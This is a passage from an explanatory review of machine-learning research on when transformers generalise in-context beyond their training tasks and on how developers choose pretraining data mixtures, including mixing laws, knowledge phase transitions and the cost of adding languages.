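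Models trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including on functions almost directly opposite the centre of the cap. With noise in the examples, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

A 120-degree cap leaves out only about 6% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of the surface lies near the equator. But Goddard and colleagues found about the same threshold in three dimensions, where such a cap leaves out 25%. The functions in the farthest test band are also far from any training function. A function 175 degrees from the centre of a 120-degree cap is 55 degrees from the nearest function inside it. The threshold did not change when the team varied the number of layers from 2 to 10.

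Goddard and colleagues compared the models with ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function, which uses no knowledge of the cap. With few examples, models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees did better than least squares on functions from their own cap. This is because 5 noiseless examples leave half of a ten-dimensional vector undetermined, which gives least squares an average squared error of 0.5. For a 15-degree cap, always answering with the vector at its centre gives an error of at most 0.07, without using any examples. With many noiseless examples, least squares becomes exact, and the model trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares even on functions from that cap.

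The models trained on wide caps had errors close to those of least squares. They lost the advantage with few examples, but their method works on the whole sphere.

That exchange is surprising, because the training loss doesn't measure accuracy outside the cap. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, starts with a probability for every function and multiplies it by how well the function fits the examples. Functions outside the cap start with a probability of zero, which stays at zero however many examples the predictor gets. If the right function is outside the cap, the predictor can at best end up with the nearest function inside it. For a 135-degree cap and a function 175 degrees from the centre, the nearest one is 40 degrees away, which gives a squared error of 0.47. The transformer's error there was close to zero, so it can't have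 been using the Bayes-optimal method.

Departing from the optimum reduces accuracy only slightly in this case. With 50 noise-free examples of a function with 10 weights, least squares is exact inside the cap too, so it is less accurate than the optimum only when there are few examples. With noise, knowing the cap remains useful at larger numbers of examples, which may be why the threshold was higher.

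Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of training functions along with the width of the cap, using between 4 and 2,048 functions and training 480 models in all. The models fell into three regimes:

| Training functions | Error on new functions inside the cap | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the width of the cap | High | High |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low | High |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low | Low |

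The number of training functions needed depends on the width of the cap they come from. When a small number came from a wide cap, they were so spread out that the model did poorly even on new functions between them. Someone who can train on only a few tasks may therefore do better in-domain by choosing similar ones, but the model won't work on very different tasks.

The threshold also appears in tasks other than linear regression. Goddard and colleagues found one at about 135 degrees when the answers were yes or no. When the functions were small neural networks, it was at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how they drew the networks' parameters. The specific angle therefore has no general meaning.

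### When each strategy wins

If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is puzzling that training ever produces anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a trained model's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and the generalising predictor. The weights follow from the log odds in favour of memorising:

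log odds = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and ΔK measures how much more complex that predictor is. The constants α and γ, and a third used in ΔK, come from fitting the formula to trained models. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while ridge regression's stays the same.

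Early in training, t is small and the complexity term dominates, so the model generalises. As training goes on, the advantage in loss counts for more and can outweigh the complexity. A model may therefore learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability, while its training loss keeps improving. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

t = (ΔK/(γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks increase ΔK and reduce ΔL, because a longer list of functions leaves fewer gaps. Both changes delay the switch. If α were ½, doubling ΔK alone would make the model generalise for four times as long.

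With three fitted constants for each kind of task, the formula predicted the outputs of transformers very well throughout training, explaining 97% of the variation on average for linear regression. It also fitted the effect of model size. Wider networks memorised more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller, so a larger model may need a greater variety of tasks before it generalises. Goddard and colleagues' threshold did not change with the number of layers, but it measured how different the tasks were rather than how many there were.

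The formula applies to settings where two predictors account for nearly everything the model does, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to predictions on the training tasks, not on new ones. It also depends on a rough measure of complexity. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid that by deriving the timing from the data alone. Their documents consist of words drawn at random from one of D topics, each with its own frequencies for K words. For a new topic, the best prediction after t words is

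probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1)/(t + K)

A model can learn this counting rule from an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more data, because there are about D · K frequencies to estimate. The average excess loss of an ideal learner that specialises in the training topics is roughly

D · K/(2 × number of training tokens)

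For 512 topics and 32 words, D · K is 16,384. After ten times that many tokens, the excess loss falls to 0.05. With 8,192 topics, reaching the same excess loss takes 16 times as much data. The transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained followed these predictions closely, although the theory has no fitted constants. When there were many topics, the loss on new topics first fell along with the training loss, then rose as the model specialised. In a version with 64 words and only 32 topics, the trained model did worse on new topics than assigning every word the same probability would have done.

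Researchers disagree about whether generalisation lasts if there are enough tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained small models for four times as long and saw no return to memorising when the number of tasks was above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising in their own experiments, even with many tasks. A slow enough drift would go unnoticed in a training run of ordinary length.

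Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before, and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the parts of the network that memorise develop before those that generalise. Between the thresholds, the network generalises at first and then memorises, and the generalising period gets longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network keeps generalising, apparently because it lacks the capacity to store the chains. On this account, limited capacity protects a model's ability to handle new tasks, although it causes interference in the theory of mixed domains.

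A single model can also use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the internal activity of small transformers trained on enough tasks to generalise. On familiar tasks, the activity was close to a weighted average of the patterns for the training tasks. On new tasks, the models relied on nearly separate directions that carried statistics of the examples.

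### New functions and new kinds of function

Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning hardly works beyond the training data, while Goddard and colleagues found that it can work over a whole region that was absent from training. The results differ mainly because the experiments tested different things. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, every function is linear, so the model can estimate ten weights from the examples and apply them both inside and outside the cap. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested the sum of a line and a sine wave, which can't be fitted by either one alone. The model therefore needs a procedure that would have been useless for every sequence in training. Goddard and colleagues give much the same explanation.

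But a procedure that covers the whole family may exist without training producing it, if a narrower one works better on the training data. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model trained only on sparse functions failed on dense ones, even though both are linear, and Goddard and colleagues' own models failed when they were trained on narrow caps. Treating most weights as zero greatly improves predictions on sparse functions, just as treating the arrow as near the centre improves them on a narrow cap.

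Kwon and colleagues make the condition more precise for linear functions. In their experiments, the training functions come from two separate sets of directions, and no training function combines the two. They prove that, given enough examples, their simplified transformer also solves functions that do combine them, with no error beyond the noise. But if the test functions are tilted at an angle θ away from everything that the training directions can produce in combination, the squared error is

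q · sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of training directions and σ² the noise. At 30 degrees, the part of the error not due to noise is a quarter of what a model would get by always answering zero. At 90 degrees the two are equal. A standard transformer, GPT-2, showed the same pattern in their tests.

By this standard, much of what looks like generalisation beyond the training data is recombination of directions the data already contained. The condition seems to be necessary but not sufficient. The arrows in even a narrow cap can be combined to produce any arrow on the sphere, and sparse functions can be combined in the same way to produce other functions, yet models trained on these sets failed outside them. The theorem also doesn't cover the sum of a line and a sine wave, although this sum combines two training functions, because the sine wave's frequency is unknown and the possible functions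 therefore aren't combinations of a fixed set of directions.

A model that appears to have learned the general method may have learned only an approximation. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems became inaccurate when the target values came from a different distribution, while gradient descent, a standard algorithm for the same problems, remained accurate. Goddard and colleagues' models generalised to arrows shorter than those in training, which is a milder change.

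### From invented tasks to language

The thresholds can't be converted into advice about how many languages or websites to include in a training mixture. A linear function is a clearly defined task, and the angle between two of them measures how different they are. But researchers have no agreed way to divide web text into tasks, let alone to measure how different a recipe is from a court judgment. Raventós and colleagues raise the possibility that a moderate variety of tasks may be enough for language models to solve many new ones.

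These models are also trained differently from language models, mostly on exact numbers rather than tokens. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to remove this difference by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but they couldn't get the loss to fall much. Each sequence in a toy experiment is also a clean set of examples of one task, unlike most ordinary text.

A few tests on real language models agree with the toy results. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from 2024, a task in which a random mathematical rule assigned words to ten classes. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. A small GPT-2 trained on the task could do it, so transformers can learn it. But the rule had nothing to do with the meaning of the words, and the failure is weak evidence about new tasks that people would actually set, or about larger and more recent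 models.

Yan and colleagues found that 12 pretrained language models concentrated information about the current task in their middle layers. In one of these models, the internal activity also shifted as evidence accumulated in the input, much as in their small transformers. But their account failed on sequences with a string of balanced brackets hidden among random symbols. No short summary of the earlier text is enough to predict what comes next in these sequences, and such long-range dependencies are common in language.

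## Language models pretrained on mixed kinds of text

With real text, researchers can no longer list the tasks in the training data, but they can still control how much of the data comes from each source. They pretrain a series of models that differ only in their mixing ratios, then measure each model's loss on held-out text (text kept out of training) from each domain. Full-sized training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so most of the evidence comes from small models, whose results don't always hold for large ones.

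### How developers choose a mixture

The simplest methods are fixed rules. Proportional sampling gives each domain a weight equal to its share of the available text, and uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two. It raises each domain's share of the available text, *p*, to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

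weight_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

If two domains make up 90% and 10% of the text, T = 1 keeps those proportions, T = 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and a very large T gives nearly equal weights. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of data mixing that proportional sampling avoids heavy repetition of any single source. The other rules repeat small sources more often. To limit this repetition, UniMax spreads the weight evenly but caps the number of passes through each source.

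Developers who want a better way to choose a mixture than a rule usually train small proxy models. They can train many proxy models on different mixtures, fit a formula to the losses and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Or they can adjust each dataset's weight while training a single proxy model and use the resulting mixture for the large model. Both methods assume that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models grow.

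### Formulas for the loss of a mixture

The loss on a domain follows a fairly simple formula as the mixing ratios change. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages, always with 30 billion tokens in total. After they subtracted a constant, every percentage point added to a domain's share reduced its loss by the same proportion. For M domains, they extend this to

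L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(t_i1 · r_1 + … + t_iM · r_M)

L_i is the loss on domain *i*, and r_j is the share of domain *j* in the training data. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the mixture, k_i scales the rest, and t_ij describes how domain *j* affects the loss on domain *i*. A power law, though more usual, would give an infinite loss when a share is zero, as Dai and Zheng's noise term does.

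To test the formula, Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted the constants on 24 mixtures and predicted the losses on the other eight. The average error was 0.037 on code and less than 0.01 on books and web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88 on code and 0.10 to 0.13 on the other two.

On a larger mixture, the fitted constants suggested that most domains hardly affect each other. Dialogue seemed to help with internet text, and symbolic data such as code seemed to harm prose. But the formula can't distinguish harm from a lack of help. Suppose there are only two domains, A and B, and the target is A. The constants k = 1, t_A = −1 and t_B = 0 suggest that A helps and B does nothing, while k = 0.37, t_A = 0 and t_B = 1 suggest that A does nothing and B does harm. Both sets give the same predictions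 because the shares of A and B always add up to 1. Like other experiments with a fixed total, the mixture experiments can't show whether B interferes with learning A or only reduces A's share.

The constants in the mixing formula apply to one model size and one number of tokens. To choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens each time. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to 100 billion tokens and then to a billion parameters, and they fitted the formula to the extrapolated losses. They trained on RedPajama, a collection of web pages, code, books and other text, and aimed for a low loss on another collection, the Pile.

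The billion-parameter model with the chosen mixture matched the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture in 73% of the training steps. Ye and colleagues estimate that the default would have needed 48% more training to match the new mixture's final loss. In *Chameleon* (2025), a 684-million-parameter model trained with the same mixture weights had lower perplexity on scientific papers and code than a model with a rival mixture, but higher perplexity on books (45.1 against 39.2) and on two collections of web pages. This comparison probably understates how good their method is, because it used different training data and Ye and colleagues had tuned the weights for the Pile.

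In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues put the model size N and the number of training tokens D into the formula itself:

L = E + 1/(C_1 · h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k · h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h_i is the share of domain *i*, C_i measures how useful that domain is for the target, and γ_i describes how its usefulness grows with its share. The other terms are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues used. The target doesn't have to be one of the training domains.

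In this additive version, the best mixture is the same for every model size and every amount of training. Shukor and colleagues also tried a joint version, in which A and B depend on the mixture. For example, A becomes

(a_1 · h_1 + … + a_k · h_k)^γ_A

where the a's and γ_A are further constants. A larger model can then have a different best mixture from a smaller one.

They fitted both versions to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from seven domains. They then used the fits to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. The average error was 1.39% of the loss for the additive version and 1.30% for the joint one. For individual domains, the additive version's error ranged from 0.31% on a collection of web pages to 4.45% on Wikipedia. An error of 1.4% on a loss of 2.5 is 0.035, which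 is enough to rank two similar mixtures in the wrong order. They tested only four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, so the evidence at large sizes is limited.

A formula can still pick a good mixture if its errors are similar for all the candidates. Shukor and colleagues used the additive version to choose mixtures for either a low average loss on the seven training domains or a low loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not in the training data. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on each chosen mixture, one on a uniform mixture and one on the default proportions, each with 150 billion tokens.

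Each optimised mixture gave the lowest loss on its own target. The model trained on the mixture optimised for OpenHermes also scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 32% for the mixture optimised for the average, 30% for the uniform mixture and 25% for the default, which is what guessing would get. On six of the other seven benchmarks, the four models were within three points of one another.

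Researchers disagree about how much the best mixture depends on scale. Shukor and colleagues found that, for models trained on images and text, the additive version chose mixtures that did about as well as the joint version's, so a single mixture may be adequate over a fair range of model sizes. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* argues that earlier formulas extrapolate poorly to large models. Mixtures chosen with its formula, in which size and mixture interact, led to higher benchmark accuracy in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time.

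### How the methods compare with equal shares

A method for choosing mixtures should at least beat giving every domain the same weight, which requires no trial runs. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with this baseline on six combinations of domains, using models with 160 million parameters. Within each combination, every final model trained for the same number of steps. The score was the average perplexity across the domains in the mixture.

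| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations where it beat equal shares (out of 6) | Worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | One per domain | 5 | +0.55 |
| Trying 10 mixtures and keeping the best | 10 | 4 | +0.49 |
| Ye and colleagues' formula | 10 | 4 | +1.64 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.20 |

Skill-It first trains a model on each domain to measure how that domain affects the others. DoReMi gives more weight to domains where a trial model is furthest behind a reference model, and DoGE favours domains whose training updates would also reduce the loss on other domains. Chen and colleagues developed Aioli after seeing these methods fail. It tries different mixtures in short stretches during the final run and adjusts the weights according to how the losses change. Aioli beat giving every domain an equal share every time, but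 it lowered perplexity by only 0.27 points on average, where perplexities ranged from about 17 to 47.

The main problem was estimating the formulas' constants accurately from a few trials. Ye and colleagues' formula explained 99% of the variation in loss when Chen and colleagues fitted it to a full set of training runs. But with seven domains, the formula has nine constants per domain, and the comparison allowed only ten runs to estimate them. When all the trials together could use only half as much training as the final run, the model trained on the formula's seven-domain mixture had a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares.

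This comparison somewhat favours equal shares, because the score also gives every domain equal weight. The runs were also tiny: at the stated batch size, even the longest used only about 650 million tokens. Shukor and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did beat equal shares on average loss, with a formula fitted to many more runs. The formulas seem worth using when a developer can run enough trials, and equal shares are a sensible choice otherwise.

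### When a small model ignores a domain

Even a large number of trials can mislead if the trial models are too small to learn anything from a domain. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with biographies of fictional people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random, so a model can know them only by memorising them. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were reordered and reworded. In the test, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and only an exact match counted.

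Gu and colleagues mixed the biographies with web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a fixed total of 32 billion tokens in the main runs. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them until they made up more than about 30% of the training mix. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero when their share was 30% or less and 80% when it was 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold. The change was just as abrupt when the share was fixed and model size increased.

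When the total amount of training is fixed, a model might fail to learn biographies that make up a small share of the data simply because each one appears too few times. Gu and colleagues therefore trained the 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The model still learned almost none of them. In the shorter runs, it started to learn them at shares above 30%, even though each biography appeared only a few hundred times. The share therefore mattered more than the number of exposures.

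The amount of training needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to the share when the share was above 40%. Below that, it rose much faster. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted even by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold when the task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

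They explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack, where the items with the most value per unit of space go in first. As in Dai and Zheng's theory, capacity goes wherever it reduces the average loss the most. All the facts in the biographies are equally common, so each unit of capacity used for them lowers the average loss by the same amount, r · p, where *r* is the share of biographies in the training data and *p* is how often each fact comes up within them.

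Web text has diminishing returns. If the loss on it falls as A/M^α, where M is the capacity already spent on it, the next unit of capacity lowers the average loss by

(1 − r) · α · A/M^(α+1)

The model should therefore use its capacity for web text until this value drops to r · p, at which point the biographies become worth storing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of capacity is worth 4r when used for biographies and (1 − r) · 10,000/M² when used for web text. Storing all the biographies takes 50 units.

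| Share of biographies | Capacity below which the model learns none | Capacity at which it knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 200 |
| 20% | 100 | 150 |
| 30% | 76 | 126 |

When biographies make up 20% of the training text, a model with a capacity of 100 learns none of them, although it could store them all twice. Training it for longer doesn't help, because making room for a biography would raise its average loss. A model with a capacity of 150 learns every biography. The change is sudden because all the facts are equally common, so storing them begins to reduce the average loss at the same capacity. In Dai and Zheng's theory, some skills are more common than others, so a domain's loss changes more gradually.

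A mixture that works for a large model can therefore fail for a small one. In the example, a 10% share of biographies is enough for a model with a capacity of 200. A model with a capacity of 100 would be trained on a tenth less web text and gain nothing from the biographies. It would need a share above 20%, but using that share for the larger model would reduce its web text for no benefit. A developer who tested the 10% mixture only on the small model would wrongly conclude that the biographies were useless.

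The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Larger Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models also generally answered questions about less popular topics, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

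The theory implies that discarding data can help. If fewer biographies make up the same share of the training data, each one appears more often and may pass the threshold. Keeping 56% of the 1.28 million biographies raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to about 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. When Gu and colleagues used real Wikipedia biographies at a share of 10%, adding compact notes of each person's name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

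Real sources contain both common and rare facts, so a whole dataset such as Wikipedia is unlikely to have one sharp threshold, though each fact in it may have one. The explanation also assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, which would be false for most real sources. The problem may well affect actual models, though. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open language model.

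### When a short trial hides repetition

Shortening a trial run can cause the opposite error by making a scarce source look better than it is. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles. They looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on unseen WikiText after training on 3.74 billion tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or about five passes through the WikiText set.

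A trial with a sixteenth of the full run's tokens uses about 232 million. Even if they all come from WikiText, the model sees that dataset only twice, so the trial can't show the harm from heavy repetition. The best mixture in the trial was pure WikiText, which is 85 percentage points more WikiText than in the best mixture for the full run.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. If the trial uses only a sixteenth of the WikiText documents, each mixing ratio gives the same number of passes as in the full run. The trial's best mixture was then within 10 points of the right one. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with medical abstracts instead of WikiText, this correction reduced the error from 70 points to 15. In all these comparisons, the total number of training tokens was fixed at each run length, and only the corrected trials reduced the number of unique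 target tokens.

The correction didn't work for a model with 30 million parameters. The model's best mixture in the full run involved about 24 passes through WikiText, and a sixteenth of the articles was too little text for it to learn from. The corrected trial was off by 55 points and the ordinary one by 25.

Running ordinary trials of several lengths and extending the trend also works. For the largest model, using two lengths reduced the error to 9 points and using four reduced it to about 1, lower than with the corrected trials. But for each mixture tested, the four trials together used 94% as many tokens as the full run, compared with 6% for one short trial. The correction is therefore most useful to a developer who can run only short trials.

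Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a straight-line extrapolation, so they didn't directly test the formulas of Ye and colleagues or Shukor and colleagues. The law fitted by Sedova and colleagues should be better suited to scarce data than either formula, because it accounts for repetition and they don't. Zhou and colleagues also measured loss only on the scarce, high-quality sources. A developer who also cared about web text would want less WikiText, and the error of the short trial might then be smaller.

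### Specialists and generalists

With unlimited capacity and data, a generalist would predict text almost as well as a specialist. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* that the ideal model for a mixture predicts the weighted average of what ideal specialists would predict. Each specialist's weight is proportional to its domain's share of the training data multiplied by the probability of the text so far in that domain. If the mixture is half code and half prose, and the text so far is 99 times as likely in code as in prose, the code specialist gets 99% of the weight.

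This also limits how much mixing can increase the loss. The ideal mixed model assigns any document from a domain at least λ times the probability that the specialist assigns it, where λ is the domain's share of the training data. Its total extra loss on the document is therefore at most ln(1/λ). For a domain with a 10% share, the limit is 2.3 nats, or 0.0023 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. If a real mixed model does much worse than a specialist, the cause must be limited capacity, limited data or imperfect training.

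Belenki and colleagues also chose mixtures using specialists, which were small models each trained on one domain. They averaged the specialists' predictions, weighted by the proposed mixing ratios, and calculated the loss of this blend. Adding the result to a simple linear predictor raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses from 0.65 to 0.95. Using 25 trial models of 280 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, they found a mixture that gave a billion-parameter model a lower loss than the mixtures from DoGE and DoReMi. The total number of training tokens was fixed at each scale. The blend leaves out anything a model might learn from one domain that helps with another, so its success suggests that such transfer has little effect on the ranking of these mixtures.

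An organisation with specialist text rarely has enough of it to pretrain a good model on that text alone, so it usually fine-tunes a general model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, from the company DatologyAI, compares this with mixing the same text into pretraining and then fine-tuning as usual. The main experiments used models with a billion parameters. They fixed the pretraining total at 200 billion tokens and the unique specialist text at about 300 million tokens of music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. When mixed into pretraining, the specialist text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens.

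The number of passes through the specialist text was not fixed, so the models that saw it early had many more in total. To make the comparison fairer, the team fine-tuned every model until its loss on unseen specialist text stopped falling, so more passes during fine-tuning would not have helped the ordinary models.

| Specialist text | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Reduction in pretraining needed for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
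|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The last column compares the billion-parameter models with a larger model that was trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on proofs.

Early mixing also helped outside the specialist domain. Before fine-tuning, models pretrained with and without specialist text had about the same loss on general text. Fine-tuning then made predictions on general text worse, but less so for the models pretrained with specialist text, which needed less adjustment. At equal size, these models therefore performed better on both specialist and general text after fine-tuning.

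The likely reason is that general text reduces overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, the loss on unseen specialist text began to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the model could go through the same text dozens of times, because general text filled most of each batch. Even a model that had seen the music data 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. Adding general text to the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting, but the model still did worse than one that had seen the specialist text in pretraining.

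Mixing in specialist text early helped more when the general data contained little similar text. In an English-to-Japanese translation test with 160-million-parameter models and a fixed number of pretraining tokens, the gain from early mixing rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of ordinary Japanese text fell from 10% to 0.1%.

Longer pretraining calls for a smaller share of specialist text, because the number of passes keeps growing. With 300 million tokens of music notation, a 10% share was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, but 2% was best beyond 240 billion. The team modelled this by splitting the loss on unseen specialist text into two parts:

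L_test = (A · T^b + C) + G · T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens. The part in brackets is the loss on the specialist text used for training, which falls because *b* is negative. The last term is the gap in loss between seen and unseen text, which grows because *g* is positive. The constants other than A depend on the share of specialist text. Using only runs with shares of up to 5%, the team correctly predicted that a model trained on 10% specialist text would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

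Early mixing can fail if there is too little specialist text. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music notation, the benefit shrank in long runs and could become negative, even when the notation made up only 0.1% of the training data. For the 30-million-token set, adding the notation only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it from the start. The 3-million-token set still led to overfitting when added this late.

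## Language models trained on one language or many

Researchers have measured the performance lost by mixing datasets more fully for languages than for any other kind of domain. Web collections contain usable text in hundreds of languages, in enormously different amounts, and a document's language is usually clear. MADLAD-400, for example, has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili. A developer therefore has a strong reason to add other languages when training a model for Swahili, but much less reason when training one for English.

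### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, gave this problem its usual name, the curse of multilinguality. They were developing XLM-R, Facebook's model for 100 languages, which learned by filling in masked words. They pretrained models of one size on 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. With more than 15, accuracy fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

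"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale" attributes the drop in accuracy from adding many languages to each language getting a smaller part of the model's capacity. The paper tests this by widening the model as languages are added. The wider model with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 still lagged behind. The paper attributes this remaining gap to the vocabulary, which had 150,000 tokens however many languages shared it. In a separate test with 100 languages, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised average accuracy by 2.8%, even though the rest of the model was shrunk to keep the number of parameters constant.

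If the total amount of training is fixed, some of the decline may come from having less data for each language. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tests this on the task of rewriting informal spellings in standard form. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 52% when the total amount of data was capped and by about 40% when it grew with the number of languages. Having less data per language therefore made the decline worse but didn't cause most of it.

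### A formula for adding languages

None of this tells a developer how much larger a model for more languages has to be. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, answer that with 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, using models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and testing them in 48 languages. In one group of runs, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each. They fitted the losses, along with those of models trained on one or two languages, to

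L = L∞ + A · K^φ/N^α + B · K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens *per language*. With one language, the formula reduces to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. A positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, so the model performs like a smaller one. A negative ψ means that text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in the target language.

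The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a developer quadruples the number of languages and keeps the model size and the tokens per language the same, the capacity term rises by 16% (4^0.11 = 1.16) because the languages compete for capacity. The data term falls by 5% (4^−0.04 = 0.95) because training on one language helps slightly with the others.

To keep the loss on every language where it was, the developer can restore each term to its old size. If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, that requires

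- r^(φ/α) times as many parameters
- r^(ψ/β) times as many tokens per language, or r^(1 + ψ/β) times as many in total

Longpre and colleagues calculate that to cover four times as many languages, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language therefore needs about 32% less text than before (2.74 / 4 = 0.685). To cover twice as many languages, the model needs 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total tokens, according to Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) in a summary of the work for Google Research.

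Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Quadrupling the number of languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens, and therefore 3.84 times the compute. Training four separate models of the original size would take 4 times the compute, so sharing one model saves hardly any. It mainly saves text and storage, because the four separate models would need 4 times the original tokens and parameters in total.

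The 32% figure is less certain than it looks. It implies that the data exponent, β, is about 0.15. With β that low, the loss falls very slowly as text is added, so cutting the data term by even 5% takes a lot more text. When Longpre and colleagues fitted single-language models, β was about 0.4 or more for five of the six languages. With β = 0.4 and the same ψ, each language would need only 13% less text. The formula also assumes that no language runs out of fresh text.

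For mixtures with unequal shares, they fitted a different formula, which replaces D in the data term with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = D_target + τ₁ · D₁ + τ₂ · D₂ + τ₃ · D₃ + τ_other · D_other

The formula also discounts repeated text. Each τ is an exchange rate between another language and the target. Three languages get their own rate, and the rest share one. On mixtures not used in the fitting, this version explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% for a version with a single rate for all other languages. The choice of languages in the mixture clearly matters, and a formula that only counts languages omits it.

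### Which languages help each other

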